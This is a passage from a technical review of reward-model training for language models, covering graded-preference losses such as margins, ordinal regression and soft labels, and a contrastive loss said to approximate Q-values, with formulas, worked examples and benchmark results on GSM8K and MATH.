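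A second version matched every pair with two weaker ones. Its accuracy on held-out preferences rose to 80.0%, from 71.2% with no margin, but its reasoning score fell to 69.8. Accuracy rose slightly further when the team replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, so most of the gain must have come from how the method sampled the pairs.

Other methods calculate the margin without extra labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases it on the reward model's own confidence. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a large margin when the network underneath the reward model assigns a much higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. They put this margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss, add a loss for predicting text, and report a 13% improvement over plain Bradley-Terry in ranking role-play responses.

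Such a margin increases the weight of pairs that the network already ranks the same way as the label, whereas focal loss decreases it. This could make training worse in mathematics, because if the network assigns a higher probability to a common mistake than to an unusual correct solution, the margin is negative and the pair that could correct this gets less weight.

### Modeling the grade itself

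The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in these losses are arbitrary, since nobody has shown that "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that hand-set margins and multipliers aren't derived from any model of how people choose a grade. Three recent methods start from such a model, or from a model of the score.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat a grade as a probability. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. If Z is the probability attached to the label, the loss is

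loss = −Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ)

With Z = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With Z = 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.10, so training no longer widens the gap without limit. For the example pair, whose gap is 0.8, the gradient weight falls from 0.310 to 0.060. For a tie, Z is 0.5 and training pulls the two scores together.

The method assumes that, averaged over annotators, the label for each pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that under this assumption finer grades have the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels but a smaller upper bound on overfitting, because they contain less random noise. The assumption is demanding. For example, everyone might prefer the first response but grade it only slightly better because it has one fewer typo. The average label would then be below the true share, which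 is 100%.

Their experiment simulated the labels. A 27B reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the team drew labels from it with two, three or five levels. They then trained two small models five times with each kind of label. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
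| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level, and five levels did almost as well as the exact probability. However, the labels were simulated to satisfy the method's main assumption, so the experiment measured the benefit of finer labels under ideal conditions.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between grades from the data. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In their model, a pair's grade depends on where its gap falls among a series of thresholds, with some random variation. For a grade whose interval runs from threshold a to threshold b, the probability is

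P(grade) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

and the loss is its negative logarithm. Suppose that "slightly better" begins at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with matching negative thresholds for the other direction. At a gap of 0.8, the probabilities are 24% for "slightly better", 23% for "better", 10% for "much better", 21% for a tie, and 21% for the other response being better.

For a middle grade, the loss is lowest when the gap Δ is halfway between the two thresholds. If annotators call one response "slightly better" and the gap is 3.0, above that midpoint, training reduces the gap, which a margin loss never does. The top grade has only a lower threshold, a, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − a), a Bradley-Terry loss with a learned margin.

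Hand-set margins are also less arbitrary than the objection implies, because they can be interpreted as allowing for ties. With a margin of 1 and a reward gap of 0.8, the shifted formula gives the preferred response a 45% chance of winning and the rejected one a 14% chance. In a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, which Liu, Pan and colleagues discuss, the remaining 41% is the chance of a tie.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested three versions of ordinal regression against hand-set margins, scaling and soft labels like those of Liu, Pan and colleagues. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of NVIDIA's two datasets. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve comparisons across RewardBench and RM-Bench.

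It did not improve mathematics accuracy on RM-Bench, averaging 54.8% across the six combinations of model and dataset, against 55.5% for scaling and 55.4% for hand-set margins. It was not the best method in any of the six. Guessing would give 50%, so none of these reward models could judge mathematics well. On RewardBench's reasoning category it averaged 73.1%, ahead of soft labels at 70.7%, scaling at 70.0% and hand-set margins at 64.6%, but that category has the formatting flaw.

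In a separate test that included plain Bradley-Terry, the symmetric version made 282 errors on RewardBench and Bradley-Terry made 433. The symmetric version's average score gap on the pairs it got wrong was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83. The difference in errors is more meaningful, because scores have no fixed unit and Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the thresholds small, which probably shrinks the model's score gaps on all pairs, including those it gets right.

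*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over grades from 1 to 9. The language model already assigns a probability to each digit as the next token, so the method needs no scalar head. The chance that the preferred response wins is the chance that its grade is higher when the model draws a grade for each response independently:

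P(preferred wins) = Σ_s p_preferred(s) · P(rejected grade < s)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With only three grades, for example, the preferred response might have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for grades 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred response then gets the higher grade with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The loss doesn't count the 0.29 chance of equal grades as a win, so training moves the two distributions apart. The final score is the average grade, which is 2.3 for the preferred response and 1.7 for the rejected one.

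A continuous version of the method reduces to Bradley-Terry when each response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape, because the difference between two such variables follows a logistic distribution. The version with nine grades can also represent a response that some people would rate 2 and others 8. It needs only ordinary preference pairs, since the grades are in the model's output and not in the labels.

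The experiments used about 130,000 pairs and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry in the 32B model lowered its benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On PPE Correctness, which uses tasks with checkable answers, the 32B model with the new loss scored 66.1, slightly below the 66.7 of a 27B Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model had a different base, so this comparison is weak evidence about the loss, but it shows that a Bradley-Terry model can reach the same level.

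*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also tests an extension that labels each response good, normal or bad and favors the matching part of the scale. PPE Correctness includes problems from MATH, and on these the extra labels helped at every size:

| Model size | MATH, preference pairs only | MATH, with quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| 14B | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| 32B | 73.2 | 76.8 |
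| 72B | 75.9 | 77.1 |

The gains of 1.2 to 3.6 points are the clearest sign in these experiments that a richer label can help with mathematics. They came from labeling each response rather than grading the pair. For a mathematical solution, "good" and "bad" largely mean correct and incorrect, so the extra information resembles what a classification loss uses.

### Grading a correct solution against an incorrect one

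In its 2024 guidelines, NVIDIA told annotators to choose "much better" whenever one answer is correct and the other isn't. If a dataset contains only such pairs, they all get the same grade, so the grades add no information. Scaling the loss by grade then multiplies every pair's loss by 3, which doesn't change which scores minimize it, and the usual optimizers largely cancel a constant factor. A margin that depends on the grade likewise becomes the same for every pair.

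If everyone prefers the correct solution, the probabilistic methods reduce to the Bradley-Terry loss. In the loss of Liu, Pan and colleagues, Z is 1, which makes it exactly Bradley-Terry. Their noise reduction also disappears, because a yes-or-no label already equals the true probability. In the symmetric version of ordinal regression, only the threshold for the top grade would matter. Lowering that threshold always reduces the loss, so the threshold would shrink toward zero and leave Bradley-Terry.

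Grades still have an effect when a dataset mixes mathematics with chat. Under the scaled loss, a correct-incorrect pair would count three times as much as a chat pair marked "slightly better". A developer could get a similar result by adding more mathematics to the data.

A fixed margin could also help if training otherwise neglects these pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin alone brought only minor gains on strong preferences, because the responses already differed a lot. That finding may not apply to mathematics, where one response can be as strongly preferred as possible over another that is nearly identical.

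Grades would add information only if they varied among correct-incorrect pairs. They could reflect how reliable each label is. If only 90% of solutions with a certain kind of correct answer also have sound reasoning, a soft label of 0.9 would make the target reward gap about 2.2 instead of unlimited. This would suit problems with few possible answers, where lucky guesses are common.

Grading by the size of the mistake is harder to justify. A solution that fails at line 31 of 40 might call for a smaller margin than one that fails at line 2 because it has more correct lines, or a larger margin because it is harder to tell apart from a correct solution. Both solutions count as equally wrong in best-of-n. The location of the mistake matters more when the reward model scores individual steps, where a margin can separate correct steps from wrong ones.

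Grades could be more useful for pairs that correctness can't rank, such as two failed attempts where one has a single slip and the other uses a hopeless method. Those comparisons might teach the model about partial progress, but someone would have to grade them, because checking the final answer would no longer be enough.

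## How can a contrastive loss make a reward model estimate Q-values?

Grading partial progress by hand would be expensive, but labels from checking final answers already carry some information about it. If most solutions that include a step end up correct, that step is probably good. To extract this information, Nath and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the Bradley-Terry loss. The contrastive loss makes the hidden states of matched pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The claim that these similarities approximate Q-values rests on a theorem from robotics research.

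### Reaching a goal as a probability

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that receive a goal along with the current state. The goal is itself a state, such as a puck lying at a certain spot on a table. Designers of such systems often have to write a reward function by hand, for example one based on the distance between the puck and the spot. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by defining the reward as the chance of being at the goal one step later:

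r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(next state = g | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a the action, g the goal, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value adds up the expected rewards from this step onward:

Q_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the robot is at the goal after one step, two steps and so on. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² add up to 1, so the Q-value is also a probability. If someone stopped the robot at a random moment, with early moments more likely than late ones, the Q-value would be the chance of finding it at the goal. (When states vary continuously, as a puck's position does, it is a probability density.) With γ = 0.9, an action that gets the robot to the goal in three steps and keeps it there has a Q-value of 0.81, while one that takes ten steps has a Q-value of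 0.39.

Eysenbach and colleagues start counting at the current state instead of the next one, and their proof omits a factor of γ. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) includes that factor in the reward. The factor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the argument.

### Why the best critic gives the Q-value

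These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, especially when the states are camera images. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train a critic, which scores how well a goal fits a state and action. One network turns the state and action into a vector, and another turns the goal into a vector. The score f(s, a, g) is the inner product of the two vectors and can be any real number.

Training uses two kinds of pairs. A positive pair matches a state and action with a state that the robot really reached later in the same run. Training picks the delay between them at random, using the weights above, so short delays are more common. A negative pair matches the state and action with a future state from a random point in the data. Training then maximizes

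log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where g⁺ is the real future state and g⁻ the random one. This is ordinary classification, with real futures as one class and random states as the other.

The best possible score follows from a short calculation. One particular combination of s, a and g turns up as a positive pair with probability p(g | s, a), which is the Q-value, and as a negative pair with probability p(g), the goal's overall frequency in the data. On average it contributes

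p(g | s, a) · log σ(f) + p(g) · log(1 − σ(f))

The derivative with respect to f is p(g | s, a)(1 − σ(f)) − p(g)σ(f). Setting it to zero gives σ(f) / (1 − σ(f)) = p(g | s, a) / p(g). The left side equals e^f, so the best critic is

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

and therefore e^(f*) = Q_g(s, a) / p(g). This is Lemma 4.1 of the paper: the exponential of the best critic is the Q-value, up to a constant that depends only on the goal.

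Suppose a robot can push the puck in two ways. The Q-value for the target spot is 0.08 after the first push and 0.01 after the second, and the puck is at that spot in 2% of all sampled future states. The best critic scores the first push log(0.08/0.02) = 1.39 and the second log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. The exponentials of these scores are 4 and 0.5, which are the Q-values multiplied by an unknown constant, 1/0.02. The constant is the same for both pushes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It would matter when comparing different goals, because at equal Q-values the rarer goal gets the higher score.

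The Q-value in the lemma describes the average behavior of the policies that collected the data, including runs in which the robot was pursuing some other goal. The lemma also depends on the form of the loss. InfoNCE, a popular alternative, trains the critic to pick the real future state out of a batch. Eysenbach and colleagues show that its best critic can include an arbitrary amount that depends only on the state and action, because that amount cancels when goals are compared, and they add a penalty to control it. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same problem, since it allows an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

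In the simulated robot tasks, the contrastive critic alone was enough for the policy to choose its actions. Among the tasks that gave the robot exact positions instead of images, the hardest was moving an object between bins, and only the contrastive method solved it. In a separate test on data collected in advance, it beat every baseline in five of six maze tasks.

### The training method of Nath and colleagues

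Nath and colleagues treat writing a solution as moving toward a goal. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A language model's hidden state at a token depends on that token and everything before it, so a single vector can represent both the state and the action. A goal is the hidden state at some other token, so the same network produces the goal vectors.

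Their reward model for mathematics starts from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that already solves problems by writing Python. For each preference pair, training picks two pairs of tokens at random:

| Pair | First token | Second token | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A token in the preferred solution | A later token in the same solution | More similar hidden states |
| Negative | A token in the preferred solution | Any token in the rejected solution | Less similar hidden states |

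In the pencil problem, a positive pair might be the 180 in a correct solution and the 400 at its end. A negative pair might be a token from the correct solution and the 520 in the incorrect one.

The critic is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If c⁺ is the similarity of the positive pair and c⁻ that of the negative pair, the contrastive loss is

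contrastive loss = −log σ(c⁺) − log(1 − σ(c⁻))

and the total loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · contrastive loss

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Nath and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and chose 0.5 because it gave the most stable training.

Suppose c⁺ is 0.6 and c⁻ is −0.2. The positive pair contributes −log σ(0.6) = 0.437 and the negative pair −log(1 − σ(−0.2)) = 0.598, which add up to 1.036. Other similarities give these values:

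| Positive similarity | Negative similarity | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.627 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.036 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.836 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.627 |

The loss can't go below 0.627, because a cosine is always between −1 and 1. If the two solutions also have the earlier reward gap of 0.8, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.371 and the total is 0.371 + 0.5 × 1.036 = 0.889.

The paper prints the contrastive term without the minus signs and adds it to a loss that training minimizes. In that form, the term should be maximized, as in the work of Eysenbach and colleagues. Minimizing it would make positive pairs less similar and negative pairs more similar, which is the opposite of what the paper describes, so the omission is almost certainly a mistake.

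The method needs little extra computation, because the network already produces these hidden states for the Bradley-Terry loss. It is meant to improve the reward indirectly. The scalar head computes the reward from the hidden state at the last token, so if training organizes the hidden states by how promising a solution is, correct solutions should be easier for the head to separate from incorrect ones.

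After training, Nath and colleagues also use the hidden states directly. They run every preferred solution in the training set through the reward model and average the hidden states at the final tokens. This average serves as the goal state for all problems. The cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and the goal state is what they call the token's Q-value:

similarity at token t = cos(h_t, h_goal)

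This takes one small calculation per token, far less computation than estimating a Q-value by sampling. Scale AI, where Nath and colleagues developed the method, describes the result as the expected correctness of the solution after each token. Another approach is to read Q-values from the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens.

### Where the lemma stops applying

Nath and colleagues cite the lemma to explain why their similarities approximate a Q-function up to a multiplicative constant. The problems below come from comparing the formulas in the two papers, not from an experiment.

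The lemma requires a critic that can take any value, but a cosine lies between −1 and 1. Its exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, so the best step can never appear more than 7.4 times as likely to reach the goal as the worst step. In the pencil problem, a single mistake cut the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.05, a factor of 17.

Many contrastive methods widen this range by dividing the cosine by a small constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 0.1, the critic would range from −10 to 10, and its exponential from about 1/22,000 to 22,000. Nath and colleagues' formulas don't include a temperature.

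In robotics, cosines have done poorly as critics. Eysenbach and colleagues found that scaling the vectors to a fixed length, which turns an inner product into a cosine, hurt performance. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared five similarity measures on five simulated robot tasks, and the cosine did significantly worse than the inner product and most distance-based measures. They also compared ten contrastive losses and found the original binary loss, which Nath and colleagues use, among the least effective. A more recent robotics system, *PRTS* (2026), still uses an inner product to estimate whether the robot can reach a goal. These results may not carry over to language models, whose hidden states have thousands of entries. The inner products of these hidden states can be so large that the sigmoid barely responds to changes in them, which would be a sensible reason to choose the cosine.

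The negative pairs also differ from those in the lemma. Eysenbach and colleagues draw them from all the data, which is why the goal's overall frequency appears in the denominator. Nath and colleagues draw them from rejected solutions to the same problem. Even without a limit on its range, the best critic would then be

log [frequency of this pair of states as a positive pair / frequency as a negative pair]

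Suppose that almost every solution to the pencil problem, correct or not, calculates that a crate holds 180 pencils. The critic in the lemma would score this state highly, because a policy that has just read the problem is very likely to reach it and it is rare in the data as a whole. The critic of Nath and colleagues would score it near zero, because it is about as common in rejected solutions as in preferred ones. Scoring states this way helps distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it doesn't measure the probability of reaching a state.

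Another problem is that the first token in each positive pair always comes from a preferred solution, which here means a correct one. Suppose steps A and B each appear in 100 solutions, and 90 of the solutions with step A are correct but only 10 of those with step B. The positive pairs that start from step B come only from its 10 correct solutions. They leave out the 90 failures, so they are not enough to estimate how often step B leads to success.

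The failures enter the loss only through the second token of the negative pairs, where step B appears nine times as often as step A. This still affects the similarities at test time, because one network produces all the vectors and cosine similarity is symmetric, so pushing a preferred state away from a rejected one also pushes the rejected state away from the preferred one. The symmetry is also a drawback, because a solution can only move forward, but the similarity between its first and last lines is the same in both directions. The robotics critic of Eysenbach and colleagues avoids this by using separate networks for the two vectors.

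The goal state used at test time doesn't match the lemma either, because it is an average over many solutions and no actual text produces it. With an inner-product critic, the score for an average of goal vectors would be the average of the scores for the separate goals, and those scores are logarithms. If a step made one goal four times as likely as usual and another a quarter as likely, the scores would average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, although the average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1. A cosine critic has the same problem, except that the average is weighted by the lengths of the vectors. The goal state is also the same for every problem, so it doesn't indicate whether the answer should be 400 or 380. The token's hidden state therefore has to carry all the information about whether the solution is on track, whereas in robotics the goal specifies what to reach.

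Finally, Q-values depend on the policy, so even an exact critic would give the Q-values of the policy that wrote the training solutions. Mixtral-8x7B wrote those solutions, but the ones that Nath and colleagues scored in their tests came from CodeLlama.

### Other ways to separate the pairs

A network can also reduce a contrastive loss by using features unrelated to progress. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found a clear example in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes through a maze. They first trained a critic with positive pairs from the same game and negative pairs from different games. Each game had its own maze, so the critic could tell the pairs apart almost perfectly by the wall positions. The hidden states formed a tight cluster for each maze and contained little information about how close the puzzle was to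 a solution.

Ziarko and colleagues fixed this by adding negative pairs from the same game. The walls are then identical in positive and negative pairs, so the network has to use the positions of the player and the boxes. With ideal negatives that share the context, training measures the information a state gives about its future beyond what the context gives. The new critic did better than existing methods on four of five puzzles.

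By this reasoning, Nath and colleagues were right to take negatives from rejected solutions to the same problem, and they report that negatives from arbitrary solutions worked less well. If the negative came from a problem about trains, the word "pencil" would be enough to separate the pairs. However, tokens from the same solution also share features that tokens from different solutions often don't, such as variable names and the order of calculations. The network can therefore reduce the contrastive loss by learning to represent which solution a token belongs to, without representing whether that solution is correct.

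Negatives from the same solution would remove this shortcut, but they would mainly teach the network how far apart two tokens are. That distance doesn't indicate correctness, because a wrong solution also moves steadily toward its end. To learn about correctness, the network needs comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions, ideally ones that differ in little else.

Shah, Wang and Yan ran into a similar shortcut in *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a critic for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make a target. In one early version, the critic received the original four numbers, the numbers left after an intermediate step, and a later set of numbers as the goal. It learned whether the original numbers could produce the goal and largely ignored the intermediate step.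 Such a critic is useless for solving a puzzle, because the target can always be made from the original numbers. The goal vectors had only split into even and odd numbers.

Shah and colleagues then removed the original numbers from the input and always used the final target as the goal. The new critic learned a more informative representation, but adding its feedback to the reward for correct answers still lowered the success rate after reinforcement learning, from about 80% to 70% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from about 75% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the critic with an exact calculation of whether the target was still reachable, Qwen reached 90%. Feedback on intermediate steps can therefore help, but this critic was probably too inaccurate. It was a small separate network trained without rejected solutions, unlike the reward model of Nath and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence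 about that model.

### What the similarity can still measure

Although the lemma doesn't carry over exactly, the loss can still reward a useful ordering of steps. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that training has already aligned the hidden states of preferred solutions with one direction, which also serves as the goal state, and consider how similar a particular step should be to it. Training pulls the step toward this direction when it appears in a preferred solution and pushes it away when it appears in a rejected one. If the step appears in a fraction A of preferred solutions and a fraction B of rejected ones, the loss is lowest at

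similarity = log(A / B), limited to the range from −1 to 1

In the pencil problem, the policy succeeds 60% of the time, so 1,000 attempts give 600 correct solutions and 400 incorrect ones. Suppose that 400 attempts reach the second step in the earlier table, which has a Q-value of 0.85. Of these, 340 end correctly and 60 don't. The step then appears in 340/600 = 57% of correct solutions and 60/400 = 15% of incorrect ones, and log(0.57/0.15) is about 1.33. The same calculation for all four steps gives:

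| Step | Q-value | log(A / B) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 pencils per crate | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 12 × 15 = 180 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3 × 180 = 520 | 0.05 | −3.35 | −1 |
| 520 − 140 = 380 | 0.00 | −∞ | −1 |

The similarity is high while the solution is going well and drops sharply at a mistake. A correct step in a failed solution keeps a high similarity because it also appears in many successful solutions. The Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't constrain the hidden states in the middle of a solution this way, because it uses only the score at the last token.

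However, the similarity in this calculation measures whether a step appears more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, not the step's Q-value. It therefore depends on how hard the problem is. On a problem that the policy solves only 10% of the time, a step with a Q-value of 0.70 would have a log(A / B) of 3.04 instead of 0.44, and its similarity would reach the limit of 1. The similarity therefore resembles the total advantage gained since the start of the solution more than the chance of success. The limit also hides differences among very good steps and among very bad ones.

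A similarity of zero doesn't have a fixed meaning either. Training also uses tokens from preferred solutions as the first token in each pair, which pulls them further toward the shared direction. This would raise the similarities that aren't already at the limit, so a step might need to be clearly worse than average before its similarity became negative. Discarding solutions below zero could still be useful in practice, but that cutoff doesn't follow from the formulas.

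The calculation assumes that the network gives similar hidden states to the same step in different solutions and can give each kind of step any hidden state. A network that represented variable names instead could also lower the loss, but its similarities would be less informative about correctness. The formulas allow both outcomes, so only measurements on unfinished solutions can show how well the similarities track success.

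Once the goal state is fixed, the similarity also works much like a second scalar head, with different weights and a division by the norm of the hidden state. Nath and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.98 between the similarity and the same model's reward on unfinished GSM8K solutions, so for most purposes the similarity probably adds little to the reward.

### Contrastive losses that don't involve Q-values

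A contrastive loss can also help a reward model without any theory about future states. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that its reward model produced very similar hidden states for preferred and rejected responses, and adds a contrastive loss to separate them. Like Nath and colleagues, the paper keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and gives the new loss an adjustable weight.

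One of the two losses they tried, SimCSE, passes the same response through the network twice. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units on each pass, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly. These form the positive pair, and other responses in the batch provide the negative pairs. SimCSE also uses cosine similarity, but divides it by a temperature. The other loss, SwAV, sorts the vectors into clusters and trains the network to use one version of a response to predict another version's cluster.

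The team applied these losses either to the vectors for whole responses or to the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. Neither version compares an earlier token with a later one, so nothing in either version corresponds to reaching a goal. The resulting similarities therefore can't score an unfinished solution as a Q-value would.

With SimCSE, the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses overlapped less. Policies trained on the resulting reward models had more stable rewards during PPO, and GPT-4 rated their answers slightly better for helpfulness and harmlessness. The tests used conversations rather than mathematics, but they suggest a simpler explanation for any reward improvement that Nath and colleagues found. Separating the hidden states of good and bad responses might help the scalar head even if the similarities don't estimate Q-values.

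## What did the contrastive loss gain in mathematics?

Nath and colleagues (2024) found that adding the contrastive loss made a reward model clearly better at recognizing correct solutions, and that policies trained on its scores solved slightly more problems. They trained two reward models from the same CodeLlama model, each with one pass through the same 257,584 pairs. The baseline used only the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other model added the contrastive loss.

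### Recognizing correct solutions

For the main test, CodeLlama wrote one solution to each test problem, always choosing the most probable next token. The two reward models then scored these solutions, with the following AUROCs:

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry only | With contrastive loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.047 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.090 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.029 |
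| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.013 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.044 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.080 |

Nath and colleagues call the other five benchmarks out-of-distribution because the training problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, but the benchmarks are not very different from those sets. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and the other four contain algebra problems or short arithmetic word problems. The smaller gains are also uncertain. Because algebra222 has only 222 problems, the standard error of an AUROC on it is about 0.025, so a gain of 0.029 could be chance. The gain on MATH is too large to be chance, given that its test set has 5,000 problems.

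### What a pooled AUROC measures

These AUROCs compare only solutions to different problems, so a model can score well on them without being able to pick the better of two solutions to the same problem.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two problems and ten solutions to each. Nine solutions to the first problem are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One solution to the second problem is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty solutions but 0.5 within each problem. The scores identify the easier problem but are useless for choosing between solutions to the same problem. Taking one solution from each of many such problems would also give an AUROC of about 0.9.

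This difference can be large in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Using these scores to choose the best of four responses achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

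A change in training can improve a reward model's accuracy within prompts but worsen its selection of responses across prompts. In one experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, removing the training target for each prompt's average score raised accuracy within prompts from 75.3% to 76.1%, but made the responses selected across prompts worse by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The contrastive loss could have raised the AUROC without making the model better at choosing between solutions to the same problem. Unlike Bradley-Terry, it depends on actual values and not just differences. It may therefore keep the hidden states for different problems on a more uniform scale, which would reduce the offsets between the problems' scores.

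A within-problem AUROC would settle the matter. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues calculate one for each problem that has both correct and incorrect solutions, then average the results. They cite *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which found that a similar within-question measure predicted which confidence scores would work best for weighting votes. Nath and colleagues don't report a within-problem AUROC, but they do test how well each reward model chooses among solutions to the same problem.

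### Choosing among 50 solutions

For this test they used 50 sampled solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. Each reward model ranked the 50, and the most frequent answer among the highest-ranked solutions became the final answer. Keeping only one solution is ordinary best-of-50, and keeping all 50 is majority voting. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly:

| Solutions kept | GSM8K, Bradley-Terry only | GSM8K, with contrastive loss | MATH, Bradley-Terry only | MATH, with contrastive loss |
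|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| 25 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| 50 (majority voting) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

With the contrastive loss, the top-ranked solution was correct 7.9 points more often on MATH and 3.8 points more often on GSM8K. Offsets between problems can't explain these gains, so the loss improved the ranking within problems.

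On MATH, best-of-50 selection with the contrastive model still did worse than majority voting, with 51.7% correct against 55.6%. On GSM8K the two were almost equal. Voting among only the model's five highest-ranked solutions combined the two methods and reached 59.7% on MATH, 4.1 points above ordinary voting. A single highly ranked solution can be a convincing mistake, but several are less likely to share the same wrong answer.

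The gain depends on the number of solutions kept. With the best number for each reward model, the contrastive model leads by 3.2 points on MATH and by 0.4 points (about five problems) on GSM8K.

The Bradley-Terry baseline was also weak. On MATH, using it to choose the best of 50 samples gave almost no improvement over CodeLlama's greedy decoding, which is correct 43.6% of the time. Nath and colleagues tried three weights for the contrastive loss and several ways of sampling its tokens, but report no similar tuning of the baseline. Part of the gain could come from fixing a problem that a better-tuned Bradley-Terry model wouldn't have had.

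### Scores for unfinished solutions

The contrastive loss trains hidden states throughout the text, so it is meant to help most before a solution is finished. Nath and colleagues cut solutions off at each tenth of their length and scored the partial solutions with both reward models. On GSM8K and MATH, the contrastive model had the higher AUROC at most lengths. Its AUROC also rose more steadily with length than that of the baseline, which was trained only on scores for finished solutions.

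These AUROCs also compare solutions to different problems, which makes them especially hard to interpret early in a solution. The first tenth of a solution may not contain a mistake yet, so a score that predicts the outcome at that point may largely reflect how hard the problem is.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in a different kind of score, a language model's certainty about its next tokens. They tested five models on competition mathematics and science questions. Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about whether that response was correct was concentrated near the end. Reward models may behave differently, but Nath and colleagues' test can't separate the two kinds of information.

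They also did not compare the scores with real Q-values, which would require having the policy finish each partial solution many times. Iwase and colleagues ran a smaller version of this procedure for another purpose. They cut solutions off at three quarters of their length and had the model finish them once more. When GPT-OSS-120B solved problems from the AIME 2025 competition, a correct answer reappeared 95.5% of the time and an incorrect one 61.7% of the time. Many wrong solutions could therefore still be corrected at that late stage, and an accurate Q-value would have to reflect that. The AUROCs only measure whether scores are higher for partial solutions that later turn out correct, not whether they match the probability of success.

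### Filtering by Q-value

Nath and colleagues also used the similarities directly, under the name of Q-values. They discarded a solution if the Q-value of any token fell below zero, and then took a majority vote among the rest:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of voting among all 50 | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Share of solutions correct before filtering | 74.9% | 40.2% |
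| Share of solutions correct after filtering | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Solutions discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
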